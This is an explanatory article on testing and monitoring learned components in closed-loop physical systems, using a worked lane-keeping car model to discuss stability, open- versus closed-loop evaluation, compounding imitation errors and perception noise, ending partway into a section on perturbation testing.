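# Testing and monitoring learned components that control physical processes

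## The loop of sensor, learned component, actuator and plant

A learned component is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use such components to steer cars, move robot arms and fly drones. Sensors supply the component's inputs, and motors and valves carry out its outputs, which change the physical process that the sensors measure. Testing such a system means running it before anyone depends on it, to find out whether the physical process behaves as it should. Monitoring means watching the system in service. The work draws on control theory, which studies feedback, and on software testing, two fields that developed far apart. Mandrioli's doctoral thesis, *Control-Theoretical Perspective on Feedback-Based Systems Testing* (Lund University, 2022), dates control theory to 1868, when the physicist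 James Clerk Maxwell analysed the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed. One of the first books devoted to software testing appeared in 1979.

### One cycle of a lane-keeping car

Suppose a car that steers itself along the middle of a motorway lane is 1 metre left of the centre. This offset is part of the car's state, the quantities needed to predict how it will move next. A camera photographs the road, a network turns the picture into a steering command, and a motor turns the wheels, which moves the car to the right. The next picture shows the lane from this new position, and the network computes its next command from that picture.

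Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, which here is the car on its road. The motor is the actuator, and the rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. The arrangement is a closed loop because actions change the plant and so change later observations. Real machines nest several such loops. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts the reaction time of motor-current and joint controllers at microseconds to milliseconds, while task planners work over seconds or minutes. For the lane-keeping network, the steering motor's own fast controller is part of what carries out the command.

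Two equations are enough to reproduce most of the difficulties that matter for testing:

x[k+1] = x[k] + b·u[k−d] + w[k]

u[k] = −K(x[k] + e[k])

The number k counts time steps. The upper equation is the plant, the lower one the sensor and the policy together.

| Symbol | Meaning for the car | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| x | true offset from the lane centre, in metres, positive to the left | 1 |
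| u | steering command | follows from the policy |
| b | actuator strength: sideways metres per unit of command | 1 |
| d | loop delay: steps from a measurement until the action based on it takes effect | 0 |
| w | disturbance, such as a gust of wind, in metres per step | 0 |
| e | sensor error, in metres | 0 |
| K | gain: how strongly the policy reacts to an offset | 0.5 |

The error e may be noise that takes a new value at every step, or an offset that stays the same over many steps. A real car also has a heading and a speed, and steering moves it sideways only by changing its heading. The example leaves out heading and speed so that a reader can check each number by hand.

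With the values in the table, each step halves the car's offset. The policy first measures 1 and commands −0.5, which moves the car to 0.5. It then measures 0.5 and commands −0.25, which moves the car to 0.25. The third command, −0.125, moves the car to 0.125.

Suppose instead that somebody had computed those commands beforehand and played them back without looking at the road. On a car that matches the model, the result is the same. On a car whose steering is a fifth weaker than the model assumes (b = 0.8), the recorded commands bring the offset to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 metres, and the car ends up permanently 0.2 metres off centre. With the closed loop, the same car goes to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216 metres and continues towards zero, because each new measurement includes the error that the last command left. Engineers use feedback for this correction, but it also makes testing harder, because a test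 that checks only where the car finally settles will pass the weak steering.

### Stability, and what it leaves open

Without errors, disturbance or delay, the two equations combine into one: x[k+1] = (1 − bK)·x[k]. The car approaches the centre when the factor 1 − bK is between −1 and 1, which means bK is between 0 and 2. At b = 5 the factor is −1.5, so each correction overshoots by more than the last and the offsets run 1, −1.5, 2.25.

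For control requirements, Mandrioli calls a loop stable if it eventually converges to an equilibrium. *Physical AI* distinguishes a weaker notion, in which a system that starts close to the equilibrium stays close, from asymptotic stability, which also requires convergence. The boundary case b = 4 shows the difference, since the car swings between 1 and −1 forever, staying within bounds without converging.

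Mandrioli lists two other basic requirements besides stability, that the plant ends up near the desired value and that it gets there in time. For a cruise control, the thesis suggests a final speed within 2 km/h of the target and at most 10 seconds to go from 50 to 70 km/h. The lane-keeping car can be stable and still miss its target. If the road slopes so that w = 0.1 at every step, the car settles w/(bK) = 0.2 metres from its target, where the steering balances the slope. *Physical AI* describes the same effect in a robot that climbs a hill below its set speed, because a policy that reacts only to the present error produces no force when that error is zero.

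*Physical AI* also points out that stability does not imply safety, since a stable robot may pass through an obstacle on the way to its goal. With b = 3.8 the factor is −0.9 and the loop is stable. But the car that started 1 metre to the left is 0.9 metres to the right one step later, where it could hit a lorry.

### Where the learning sits

Conventional software for such a car separates perception, which estimates the state from sensor data, from planning and control. Learned components can be used at any of these stages. If only perception is learned, a network estimates the offset from the image, and a hand-written rule with K = 0.5 computes the control command from it; e is then the error in that estimate. A learned predictor forecasts where the lane and the other vehicles will be over the next few seconds, and a conventional planner uses the forecast. A learned controller replaces the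 hand-written rule, so the gain may differ between small and large offsets.

Finally, a single network can turn the image directly into a steering command. A prominent example in robotics is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. Such a network merges the error e and the gain K into a single function, so it need not produce an estimated offset that an engineer could check with a tape measure.

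The learned component's position in the loop affects how much harm its mistakes can do. According to *Physical AI*, planning and constrained control can check a high-level proposal, whereas a network that commands motor torques directly leaves little room for later stages to correct it. But systems divided into separate components can lose information when one component passes its output to the next. A perception network may output "0.1 metres" for both a sharp image and a blurred one, and if it passes on only the number, the controller reacts equally strongly to both. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) use such losses to argue that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

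The learned component also includes the data pipeline that prepares the model's inputs, according to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026). By this definition, a bug that crops the camera image in the wrong place is a fault of the learned component, even if the network's weights have not changed since training.

### The test input lies outside the loop

To test a program that recognises leap years, a tester types in a year and reads the answer. The test input is what the program receives, and the test output is what it returns. Mandrioli shows that neither definition works when there is feedback, and also describes a difficulty in locating faults.

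Software in a loop receives two kinds of input. Some inputs come from outside the loop, such as the destination a passenger enters, and a tester can set them at will. Others are measurements of the plant, which depend partly on the software's own earlier outputs. In Mandrioli's example of a wheel-speed sensor, the car accelerates when the software opens the throttle, so the measured speed has to rise and a tester cannot prescribe an arbitrary speed profile. Test inputs also include conditions that affect the plant but are not inputs to the software, such as the road surface, which affects how much the car accelerates. The tester therefore varies everything exogenous to the loop, meaning everything that acts on the software or the plant from outside the loop.

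In the lane-keeping example, if the policy is given the readings 1, 1, 1, it returns −0.5 each time. A car that obeyed those commands would move to 0.5, then 0, then −0.5, so its second reading could not have been 1. The three readings fit only a car that something pushes back by half a metre at every step. Open-loop evaluation scores a component on recorded inputs that its outputs cannot change, and here it would test the policy in a situation that the tester probably did not intend. A closed-loop test fixes the starting offset, the gusts w and the errors e, and the readings then depend on the policy's outputs as well.

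Mandrioli remarks that if a sensor fault replaces the measurement with a value that no longer depends on the plant, the loop is open and the run no longer tests the feedback properly. A fault that adds an error e to the true offset keeps the loop closed.

### The verdict comes from the plant

The requirements for a self-driving car concern where the car goes and what it hits, so a tester has to judge a run by its physical outcome. In the example, this means checking x rather than u or the measured value x + e.

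*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) considers a Crazyflie, an open-source nano drone, that follows a wall at a set safety distance. Its developers assumed that its estimated position relative to the wall would stay accurate enough. In operation, the drone repeatedly hit the wall because it was already too close when its estimated position still met the distance requirement. The car can fail in the same way. When x = 0.5 and e = −0.5, the measured offset and the command are both 0, so a log of the software's inputs and outputs shows no error even though the car is half a metre off centre.

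Testers who measure the plant's behaviour must still choose which metric to use. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a drone's altitude control. After a sudden change in the requested altitude, one version overshoots and then settles exactly on target, while the other doesn't overshoot but never reaches the target. On a more irregular flight profile, the average distance between requested and actual altitude was 0.23 for both versions. The usual requirements, such as the maximum overshoot, have no clear meaning on that profile because the requested altitude changes constantly but never suddenly.

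Their remedy is to compare runs with each other. Control engineers often design for linear behaviour, in which doubling the request doubles the response, and a test run that breaks this pattern has left the range in which the design's guarantees hold. The lane-keeping example is linear, so starting the car at an offset of 2 metres instead of 1 doubles every later offset, and one run shows what would happen from many other starting points. A trained network is not guaranteed to behave this way. Passing a test from 1 metre may be very weak evidence that it would pass from 2 metres, so a tester has to cover far more starting points.

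### Design, code and physics are hard to tell apart

When one part of a loop behaves incorrectly, the others soon do as well. Mandrioli describes a car whose steering software turns the wheels less than the path planner requests. The planner receives positions it did not predict, changes the path, and the car follows a strange route. The route alone does not show whether the fault lies in the planning algorithm, the steering software or the program that estimates the car's position. Different engineers probably built these parts, using different kinds of models.

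The thesis includes a simulated experiment on a motor that should turn to a requested angle. The correct system settles in about one second. Mandrioli then altered a matrix multiplication in the code, and in a separate run a tuning parameter of the control algorithm. Both changes produced similar oscillations after each step in the requested angle, though the motor still reached it in the end, and the recordings gave no way to tell the programmer's error from the control engineer's. An extra test could: run the control equations themselves, without the code. If the oscillation disappears, the code is at fault, and if it remains, the design is. (How such partly simulated set-ups compare is a matter for the section on simulators and hardware.)

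The same ambiguity can easily arise in the lane. Suppose the offsets are 1, −0.5, 0.25. The designer may have chosen K = 1.5 by mistake. The gain may be right, but the code may multiply the command by 3 because of a confusion of units. Or the gain and the code may be right, but the steering may be three times as strong as specified. These faults produce the same offsets because b and K affect x only through their product. A log of the commands separates the strong steering from the other two faults, because its first command is −0.5 instead of −1.5, but it does not separate the design error from the code error.

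Some failures arise from the interaction between parts. Mandrioli and colleagues note that aggressive tuning makes a drone more sensitive to a fault in its positioning software than gentler tuning does. In the example, a sensor error of 0.2 metres shifts the car by 0.1 metres at K = 0.5 and by 0.3 metres at K = 1.5.

The cause of a failure is harder to find when the controller is learned. Mandrioli's extra test requires control equations that exist apart from the code, and a trained policy has none. Engineers can still run the same network in simulation on the computer where they trained it, which would expose a fault in its conversion for the car. If the failure persists, the remaining possible causes are the training data, the training objective and the simulator, and engineers have no equation to check them against.

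### Testing before use and monitoring during use

Before release, engineers choose the exogenous inputs, repeat a run as often as resources allow, and measure the true offset with equipment that the car does not carry or read it from a simulator. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm when some condition holds. It cannot choose the wind or traffic, and it usually has only the car's own sensors. In the case above, where the car is half a metre off centre but the measured offset is 0, a monitor that checks the measured offset raises no alarm either. A monitor must also act early enough for something else to take over, such as a fallback controller, a simpler controller that replaces the learned one when engineers can no longer trust it.

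A system that passes testing still needs monitoring because it changes afterward. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists wear, calibration drift, firmware changes and changes in the environment among the things that can invalidate earlier evidence. In the example, each of these would alter b, d, w or e while K stayed at 0.5. The paper also treats a system as a new unit after a change to any safety-relevant component, and engineers must assess that unit again before they deploy it.

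## Why accuracy on recorded data does not predict behaviour in the loop

Many policies for cars and robots learn by imitation. In behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert, such as a human driver, and train a network to output the expert's action for each recorded observation. They can then test the network on recordings kept out of the training by measuring how far its actions are from the expert's. Policies that do well on this open-loop evaluation can still fail when they control the plant.

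### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose a network is trained to imitate a human driver who keeps the car within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. The recordings contain thousands of pictures from this range, and the network imitates the driver closely there, but its small errors occasionally add up and carry the car to 0.3 metres. The training data contain no examples from that position, so the network's commands are probably less accurate and the car can drift further. Testing the network on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because they come from the same driver and also stay within 0.2 metres.

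*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier bound on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the network's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, every later step then carries the maximum penalty, since ε does not measure how the network acts in the states that follow a mistake. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10.

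If the network achieves the same ε in the states it visits itself, the bound falls to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 10. But when even the expert cannot recover, for instance after the car has gone through a crash barrier, u can grow in proportion to T, and the advantage disappears.

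Some tasks do show the quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a problem in which a program predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. It errs once in 1,000 steps when it receives the correct previous output. When it uses its own outputs instead, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers run the current network, ask the expert what to do in each state the network reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. In the lane example, this produces examples from 0.3 and 0.8 metres, labelled with the correct steering. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies a version of the method to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model. In simulation, SimLingo came much closer to collisions than the driving in its training data did. Further training guided by its own runs raised its driving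 score on one benchmark by 5.3 points.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Counting right and wrong actions suits discrete choices, such as moves in a board game, better than continuous commands, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can approximate a continuous command very closely without ever matching it exactly. By the count above, such a learner is wrong at every step, so the bound becomes useless. For continuous actions, the size of each error and the plant's response to it both matter.

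Suppose each of the network's commands pushes the lane-keeping car 1 millimetre too far to the left. With b = 1 and K = 0.5, each step halves the existing offset, and the car settles 2 millimetres off centre, for the same reason that it settled off centre on the sloping road. If each step instead multiplies the existing offset by 1.05, the same 1-millimetre error produces offsets of 1, 2.05 and 3.15 millimetres in the first three steps, but after 100 steps the car is 2.6 metres off centre. The factor 1.05 corresponds to K = −0.05, a policy that steers very slightly away from the centre. A network could easily steer this way in a region without training data.

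Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such growth can occur even when the plant damps errors on its own. They construct imitation problems in which the plant is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Over H steps, the learner's error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a cap. For H = 100, 1.05^H is about 130.

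The proof uses pairs of plants that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite reactions. In the paper's one-dimensional example, a plant multiplies a deviation by either 1.05 or −1.05 at each step, and the learner does not know which. Adding a reaction of −0.5 times the deviation changes the first factor to 0.55, which shrinks the deviation, and the second to −1.55, which makes it grow. No fixed proportional reaction stabilises both plants. Both are unstable when left alone, and the full proof needs more dimensions to get the same conflict with stable plants.

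The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner has only the demonstrations. It does not know the plant's dynamics and cannot try anything out.
- The learned policy reacts only to the current state, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.
- The demonstrations leave some directions of the state space unexplored. If the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert stabilises the plant, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth.

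If the plant may be unstable without control, the growth can be as fast as 2^H, and no choice of policy prevents it. These are worst cases, and the growth may be much slower in a given robot task. Still, Simchowitz and colleagues built one of their stable plants in simulation and trained networks on it. The error on held-out expert data fell during training while the deviation in closed-loop runs rose. Random commands eventually did better than the learned policies because the plant damped their effects.

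### How robot tasks respond to a wrong action

Robot policies often compute a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot executes the chunk without using new observations, so the loop is open until the chunk ends. Simchowitz and colleagues found that chunks prevented exponential error growth in their simulations, and they attribute this to the plant's stability while each chunk runs. Ordinary robot tasks may not have that stability. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested for it in twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

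At many states, Goyal added a random error, about as large as the policy's usual errors, to one action and compared the result with an undisturbed run. In the open-loop condition, the robot replayed the remaining actions. In the closed-loop condition, the policy planned again at every step. A state counted as unstable if, according to the fitted trend, the deviation at least doubled over the measurement window, and as stable if it fell by at least half. States with smaller or statistically unclear trends counted as unresolved. The table gives the open-loop results for states along recorded demonstrations of four tasks.

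| Task | Stable, 24-step window | Unresolved, 24-step window | Unstable, 24-step window | Unstable, 8-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Tool hang | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| Counter to cabinet | 0.1% | 94.0% | 5.9% | 84.7% |

The share of stable states did not exceed 7% for any task or window. The share of unstable states is much less certain because it depends strongly on the window. Far more states meet the condition of doubling within 8 steps than within 24, even though doubling within 8 requires faster growth. Goyal explains that the deviation typically rises in the first few steps and then levels off. So the plant rarely removes an error, although the theory behind long chunks assumes it does, but the error doesn't keep growing at its initial rate.

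Planning again at every step often stopped errors from clearly growing but almost never made them clearly shrink, and each task had only 3 to 88 confidently stable states in this condition. Goyal suggests training policies on deliberately disturbed states, since demonstrations alone contain little about recovery. The study is a single-author preprint done entirely in simulation. It measured how errors spread, not whether the robot completed its task, and a deviation that levels off at a few millimetres may be harmless when the robot is lifting a cube.

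### Driving scores on recordings and in the loop

In the lane-keeping example, two policies can get the same open-loop score and behave quite differently when they control the car. Suppose a recording contains moments when the car was 0.1 metres left of centre and moments when it was 0.1 metres right. The expert, with K = 0.5, commanded −0.05 and 0.05 respectively. One policy computes the same command as the expert and adds 0.05. Another always outputs 0. Both are wrong by exactly 0.05 at every recorded moment. If the car starts 1 metre left of centre, the first policy brings it to 0.1 metres from the centre and keeps it there, while the second leaves it at 1 metre. On a sloping road that pushes the car 0.1 metres sideways per step, the car settles 0.3 metres from the centre under the first policy and drifts out of the lane under the second.

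Driving researchers have run into the same problem for years. According to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026), Codevilla and colleagues noted earlier that offline results may not explain how well a vision-based model drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two later findings in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. In a 2023 planning competition, the method that came first in the open-loop ranking performed poorly in the loop. In the other finding, a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and so had no view of the road, much like the blind policy above, matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings.

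Wang and colleagues also compared seven driving models on the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, and on their driving score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. UniAD had the smallest distance (0.73) but the second-worst driving score (37.7). Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score (65.9) with a distance of 0.92. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the distance was a poor guide to which model drove best.

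Unfamiliar states explain only part of this gap. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recorded tests often penalise a plan for differing from the human driver's even when it is equally valid, and that the other road users in a recording do not react to the plan. In the loop, a controller must also convert the planned path into steering and braking. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can lie close to the recorded path and still be hard for the controller to follow.

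### Errors that change decisions

An average over all errors also hides which of them affect the plant. A car may wrongly predict that a row of parked cars will turn, yet still drive past them as it would have anyway. If it wrongly predicts that a stranded lorry will move off, it may hit the lorry. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) separates these cases with a measure called regret. After a run, engineers use the other road users' actual movements to calculate how good the car's best available plan would have been, and subtract how good its actual plan was. A wrong prediction that did not worsen the plan causes no regret.

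Regret measured as a raw difference in reward is hard to compare between situations. In one simulated scene the car hit a stopped truck, and in another it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic, yet the regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, based on how likely the planner would have been to choose each plan if it had been given the other road users' behaviour in advance. The collision then scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. This version also works for planners that have no explicit reward function. They tested it on a small wheeled robot that met a pedestrian, where a wrong prediction that led to a near-collision scored 0.307 and one that made no difference to the robot scored 0.053.

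In 96 simulated driving scenes, the 20 scenes with the highest regret overlapped by only 35% with the 20 in which the predictions were furthest from the actual paths. Nakamura and colleagues then retrained the predictor on different selections of scenes and tested it on held-back scenes. In the difficult held-back scenes, training on 20 high-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65%, from 10.8 to 3.8, while training on 20 random scenes cut it only to 7.2 and training on all 76 available scenes cut it to 1.2. The test included only three difficult scenes, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. In the 17 easier scenes, every retrained predictor reduced the average error from 0.61 to below 0.39, but the driving did not clearly improve.

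Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) give clearer evidence for the same point in *Not All Errors Matter*, with a controlled experiment on world models. These models predict how an action will change the surroundings, so that a planner can evaluate actions before taking them. The simulated agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Of the twelve numbers that described the state, six mattered for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six, such as a colour and the positions of two distractors, were irrelevant to it.

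The experimenters added noise to the predictions, either mostly to the six relevant numbers or only to the others. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.152 and 0.151, but the planner reached the goal in 37% of runs with the first and 97% with the second. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the six relevant numbers alone.

The experiment's design explains part of this gap, because the planner used only the six relevant numbers and noise in the others could not affect it. The experiment shows that total error can mislead badly, but not how often it does so for real robots. Which predictions are relevant also depends on the task. When a second task made the colour determine which of two goals was safe, a model with noisy colour predictions dropped from 97% to 82%.

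The relevant error also did not help rank the seven models, out of 55, that had learned from data. The one with the lowest relevant error reached the goal in 4% of runs. In a separate test, the experimenters trained a model only on records of random actions. These rarely included a key pickup, so the model failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards. According to its predictions the goal was unreachable, and the planner never reached it. Since pickups are rare, this failure hardly affected the average error. A tester who knows which events matter can measure the error at those events separately, as the experimenters recommend.

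### When open-loop scores are useful

Tests on recorded data are fast and repeatable. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a closed-loop evaluation in the CARLA driving simulator takes hours per model and its results vary considerably from run to run, whereas an open-loop evaluation is orders of magnitude faster. Better metrics also bring the results of recorded tests closer to those of closed-loop tests. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that uses recordings, gives a plan no points if it would cause a collision or leave the drivable area. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of the time left before a possible collision, progress along the route and ride comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. For eight models with results on both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the driving score on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

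Even there, the order changed in places. SafeDrive, the model with the best results for avoiding collisions, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison reports speed violations separately from the driving score. They also suggest that small deviations accumulating along the route contribute to the remaining gap, and these may be at least as important.

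Other researchers trust NAVSIM less. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that near-human scores on such benchmarks reflect closed-loop driving only weakly. *LaWanle* (2026) explains that NAVSIM still scores each plan on its own. Its second version adds views near the human driver's path, but the benchmark's designers rendered them in advance, so no model receives a view that its own plan produced. Such a test can check how a model reacts to a prepared deviation, but not how a sequence of deviations builds up. For this reason, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats open-loop results as auxiliary evidence.

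Error on recorded data is a better guide to closed-loop behaviour when the candidate models are similar. Wang and colleagues describe work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates followed a common power law as the researchers increased data and computing power. The relationship held within one family of network designs but not between families. A team can therefore reasonably use recordings to choose among versions of the same network, then run the best few in a closed-loop simulator. It has much less reason to reject a different design because its error on recordings is higher. In the grid experiment by Wang, Fan and Huang, the one of the seven learned models with the highest total error still reached the goal in 70% of runs.

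## Sensor noise and errors of perception

Policies also make mistakes because their observations are wrong. The harm from a wrong observation depends on the size of the error and on how the error changes from one step to the next. The lane-keeping car shows both effects with b = 1, no delay and no disturbance.

### How the error's pattern changes the outcome

Suppose the sensor error e is fresh noise, a new random value at every step with mean zero and variance σ². The two equations of the loop combine into x[k+1] = (1 − K)·x[k] − K·e[k]. After enough steps the variance of the offset settles at a value P. Since each new error is independent of the current offset, P = (1 − K)²P + K²σ², which gives

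P = Kσ²/(2 − K).

At K = 0.5, the variance of the car's position is a third of σ², so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres gives the position a standard deviation of 0.17 metres. The car varies less than the readings because each command corrects only half of the measured offset, and errors in later readings partly cancel earlier ones. A lower gain averages over more readings, and K = 0.1 reduces the variance to about a twentieth of σ². But on the sloping road (w = 0.1), the lower gain leaves the car 1 metre from the centre instead of 0.2 metres.

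A persistent offset δ has a different effect. Suppose the camera is mounted slightly askew, so that every reading is 0.3 metres too high. The car starts at the centre, reads 0.3 and moves to −0.15. It then reads 0.15 and moves to −0.225, eventually settling at −0.3, where the reading and the command are both zero. In general, the car settles at −δ for every gain that keeps the loop stable, so tuning the gain doesn't help. The loop has brought the car into the situation described earlier, in which the readings show no error.

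Many errors lie between these extremes. Glare from a low sun, for example, may distort the pictures for several seconds and then fade. A simple model of such errors is e[k+1] = φ·e[k] plus fresh noise, where φ is the correlation between one error and the next. The table compares errors that all have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, at K = 0.5.

| Error | Standard deviation of the true offset | Standard deviation of the reading |
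|---|---|---|
| Fresh at every step (φ = 0) | 0.17 m | 0.35 m |
| Correlated in time (φ = 0.9) | 0.28 m | 0.15 m |
| Constant within a run, different between runs (φ = 1) | 0.30 m | 0 m |

As the correlation rises, the car strays further and the reading becomes calmer.

Errors can also depend on the state of the plant. Suppose the network finds the lane markings only when the car is within 0.8 metres of the centre and otherwise outputs 0. A car that starts 0.7 metres from the centre returns to it as usual, but a car that starts 1 metre away stays at 1 metre. Testing only with starts within half a metre of the centre would not reveal this fault.

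Researchers find that the error of many perception systems depends on the system's state. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) studied a one-tenth-scale racing car that locates itself with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Most of its error occurred near the corner of the track. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that when robots follow each other by camera, errors grow towards the edge of the image.

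A policy's commands determine which states the plant visits, so two policies using the same camera can encounter different perception errors. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) uses the planned motion to predict the error of a position estimate. In one evaluation, this reduced the prediction loss by 2.3% overall and by 5.5% at high speeds and large offsets.

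### What policies learn from noisy readings

Engineers often add noise to a policy's training inputs so that it reacts less to errors in any one reading. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) measured how much the noise reduces this reaction and whether the benefit remains when the policy controls the robot. Malili preregistered the study by writing the question, design, decision rule and predicted numbers to a timestamped file before the data for each test existed.

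The experiments used two simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 200 human demonstrations each. In Square, the arm fits a nut onto a peg, and in Can, it picks up a can and places it elsewhere. Malili added Gaussian noise to the object's position in the training data and trained a plain neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of actions. Both policies predicted 16 actions at a time.

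The human demonstrators could see the object and steered the arm towards it. In the recordings, the arm's own position is therefore a clue to where the object is. Malili calls the resulting estimate the proprioceptive anchor, after proprioception, a robot's measurement of its own body. If the anchor has error variance V and the reading has noise variance s², the best combination of the two gives the reading the weight

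α = V/(V + s²).

Malili measured α by shifting the reading slightly and comparing the policy's response with that of a policy trained without noise. The diffusion policies acted as if their anchor were accurate to about 7 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of noise, the formula gives 49/(49 + 144), or about 0.25.

Errors-in-variables regression, the classical statistical treatment of noisy inputs, uses the same formula but takes V from a model of the demonstrations. For Square, that model estimated the anchor's error at about 30 millimetres and predicted a weight of 0.86, but the diffusion policies had a weight of 0.23. Malili then took V from the policies trained with 12 millimetres of noise and used it to predict the weight at other noise levels.

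| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The classical formula predicts the weight for diffusion policies on Square | Failed: mean error 0.245, with a limit of 0.15 |
| With V measured at 12 mm, the formula predicts the weight at other noise levels | Confirmed: all ten predictions within tolerance, mean error 0.025 (classical formula on the same ten: 0.37) |
| In closed loop, every policy follows a persistent offset fully | Mixed: 8 of 15 followed it fully and 7 partly |
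| For diffusion policies on Can, α predicts success at two new noise levels | Confirmed: success 0.758 and 0.375, predicted 0.760 and 0.402 |

The largest of the ten errors was 0.094, just within the tolerance of 0.10. A further test checked whether the policies have no anchor and instead react as if the noise were larger than it is. Such policies would make errors between 0.37 and 0.75 on the study's scale even with perfect readings. The measured errors were between 0.003 and 0.052.

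For the closed-loop test, Malili shifted every reading in a run by 10 millimetres and measured how far the gripper's aim moved when it first closed. The test was uninformative for some policies because they rarely completed the task or their α was already close to 1. The other 15 met the registered criteria. In all 15, the aim moved by a larger fraction of the shift than α, so none kept the protection it had shown in open loop, though the margin is statistically uncertain for one of them.

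The lane-keeping car loses its protection in much the same way. If noisy training reduces the car's gain from 0.5 to 0.125 (α = 0.25), a reading that is 0.2 metres wrong changes the command by 0.025 instead of 0.1, and the new policy would appear four times less sensitive in an open-loop test. In closed loop, the car still ends up 0.2 metres off centre but takes longer to get there. For the robot, a reading shifted by 10 millimetres gives the policy the same inputs as an object that is actually 10 millimetres away, until the gripper touches something. The arm's position doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the policy moved the arm there.

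Seven policies followed the shifted reading only partly. To find out why, Malili moved the real object by 10 millimetres. The MLP policies responded almost exactly as they had to the shifted reading, and the three that had followed the reading only partly also followed the real object only partly. Malili made this check after seeing the results and did not run it for the four diffusion policies, so those may have kept some protection against sensor error.

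Training with noise also lowered the success rate of diffusion policies on Can when the readings were perfect, from 100% without training noise to 88%, 65% and 22% with noise of 6, 12 and 24 millimetres. When the readings were noisy, the noise-trained diffusion policies did no better on average than those trained without noise, although noise-trained MLPs did improve on Square. Two other registered predictions, about large offsets and about the averaging of fast noise, also had mixed results.

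A curve based on the training noise alone predicted success as well as α did, so the confirmed link between α and success does not show that a low α causes failure. Every experiment ran in simulation, with Gaussian noise added to a list of coordinates rather than to camera images. Each configuration had two training runs, and each policy had 30 to 60 episodes. Real perception errors depend on viewpoint and occlusion, and nobody has tested whether the formula holds for them.

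### Adding errors to the sensor data

The most direct way to test a policy against perception errors is to alter its input. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) describes PerturbationDrive, a program that adds noise, blur, fog and other disturbances to camera images. In offline tests, it compares the model's output on the altered image with the correct output or with the output on the original. In a driving simulator, it records whether the car completes its route. A later paper, *PerturbationDrive* (2026), distinguishes between effects that the program applies independently to each frame and overlays, such as rain and smoke, that stay consistent from frame to frame.

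In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove along a public street at 20 km/h. They tried 72 disturbances on two systems. One was a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, and the other was a conventional pipeline that detects obstacles with LiDAR and plans a path around them.

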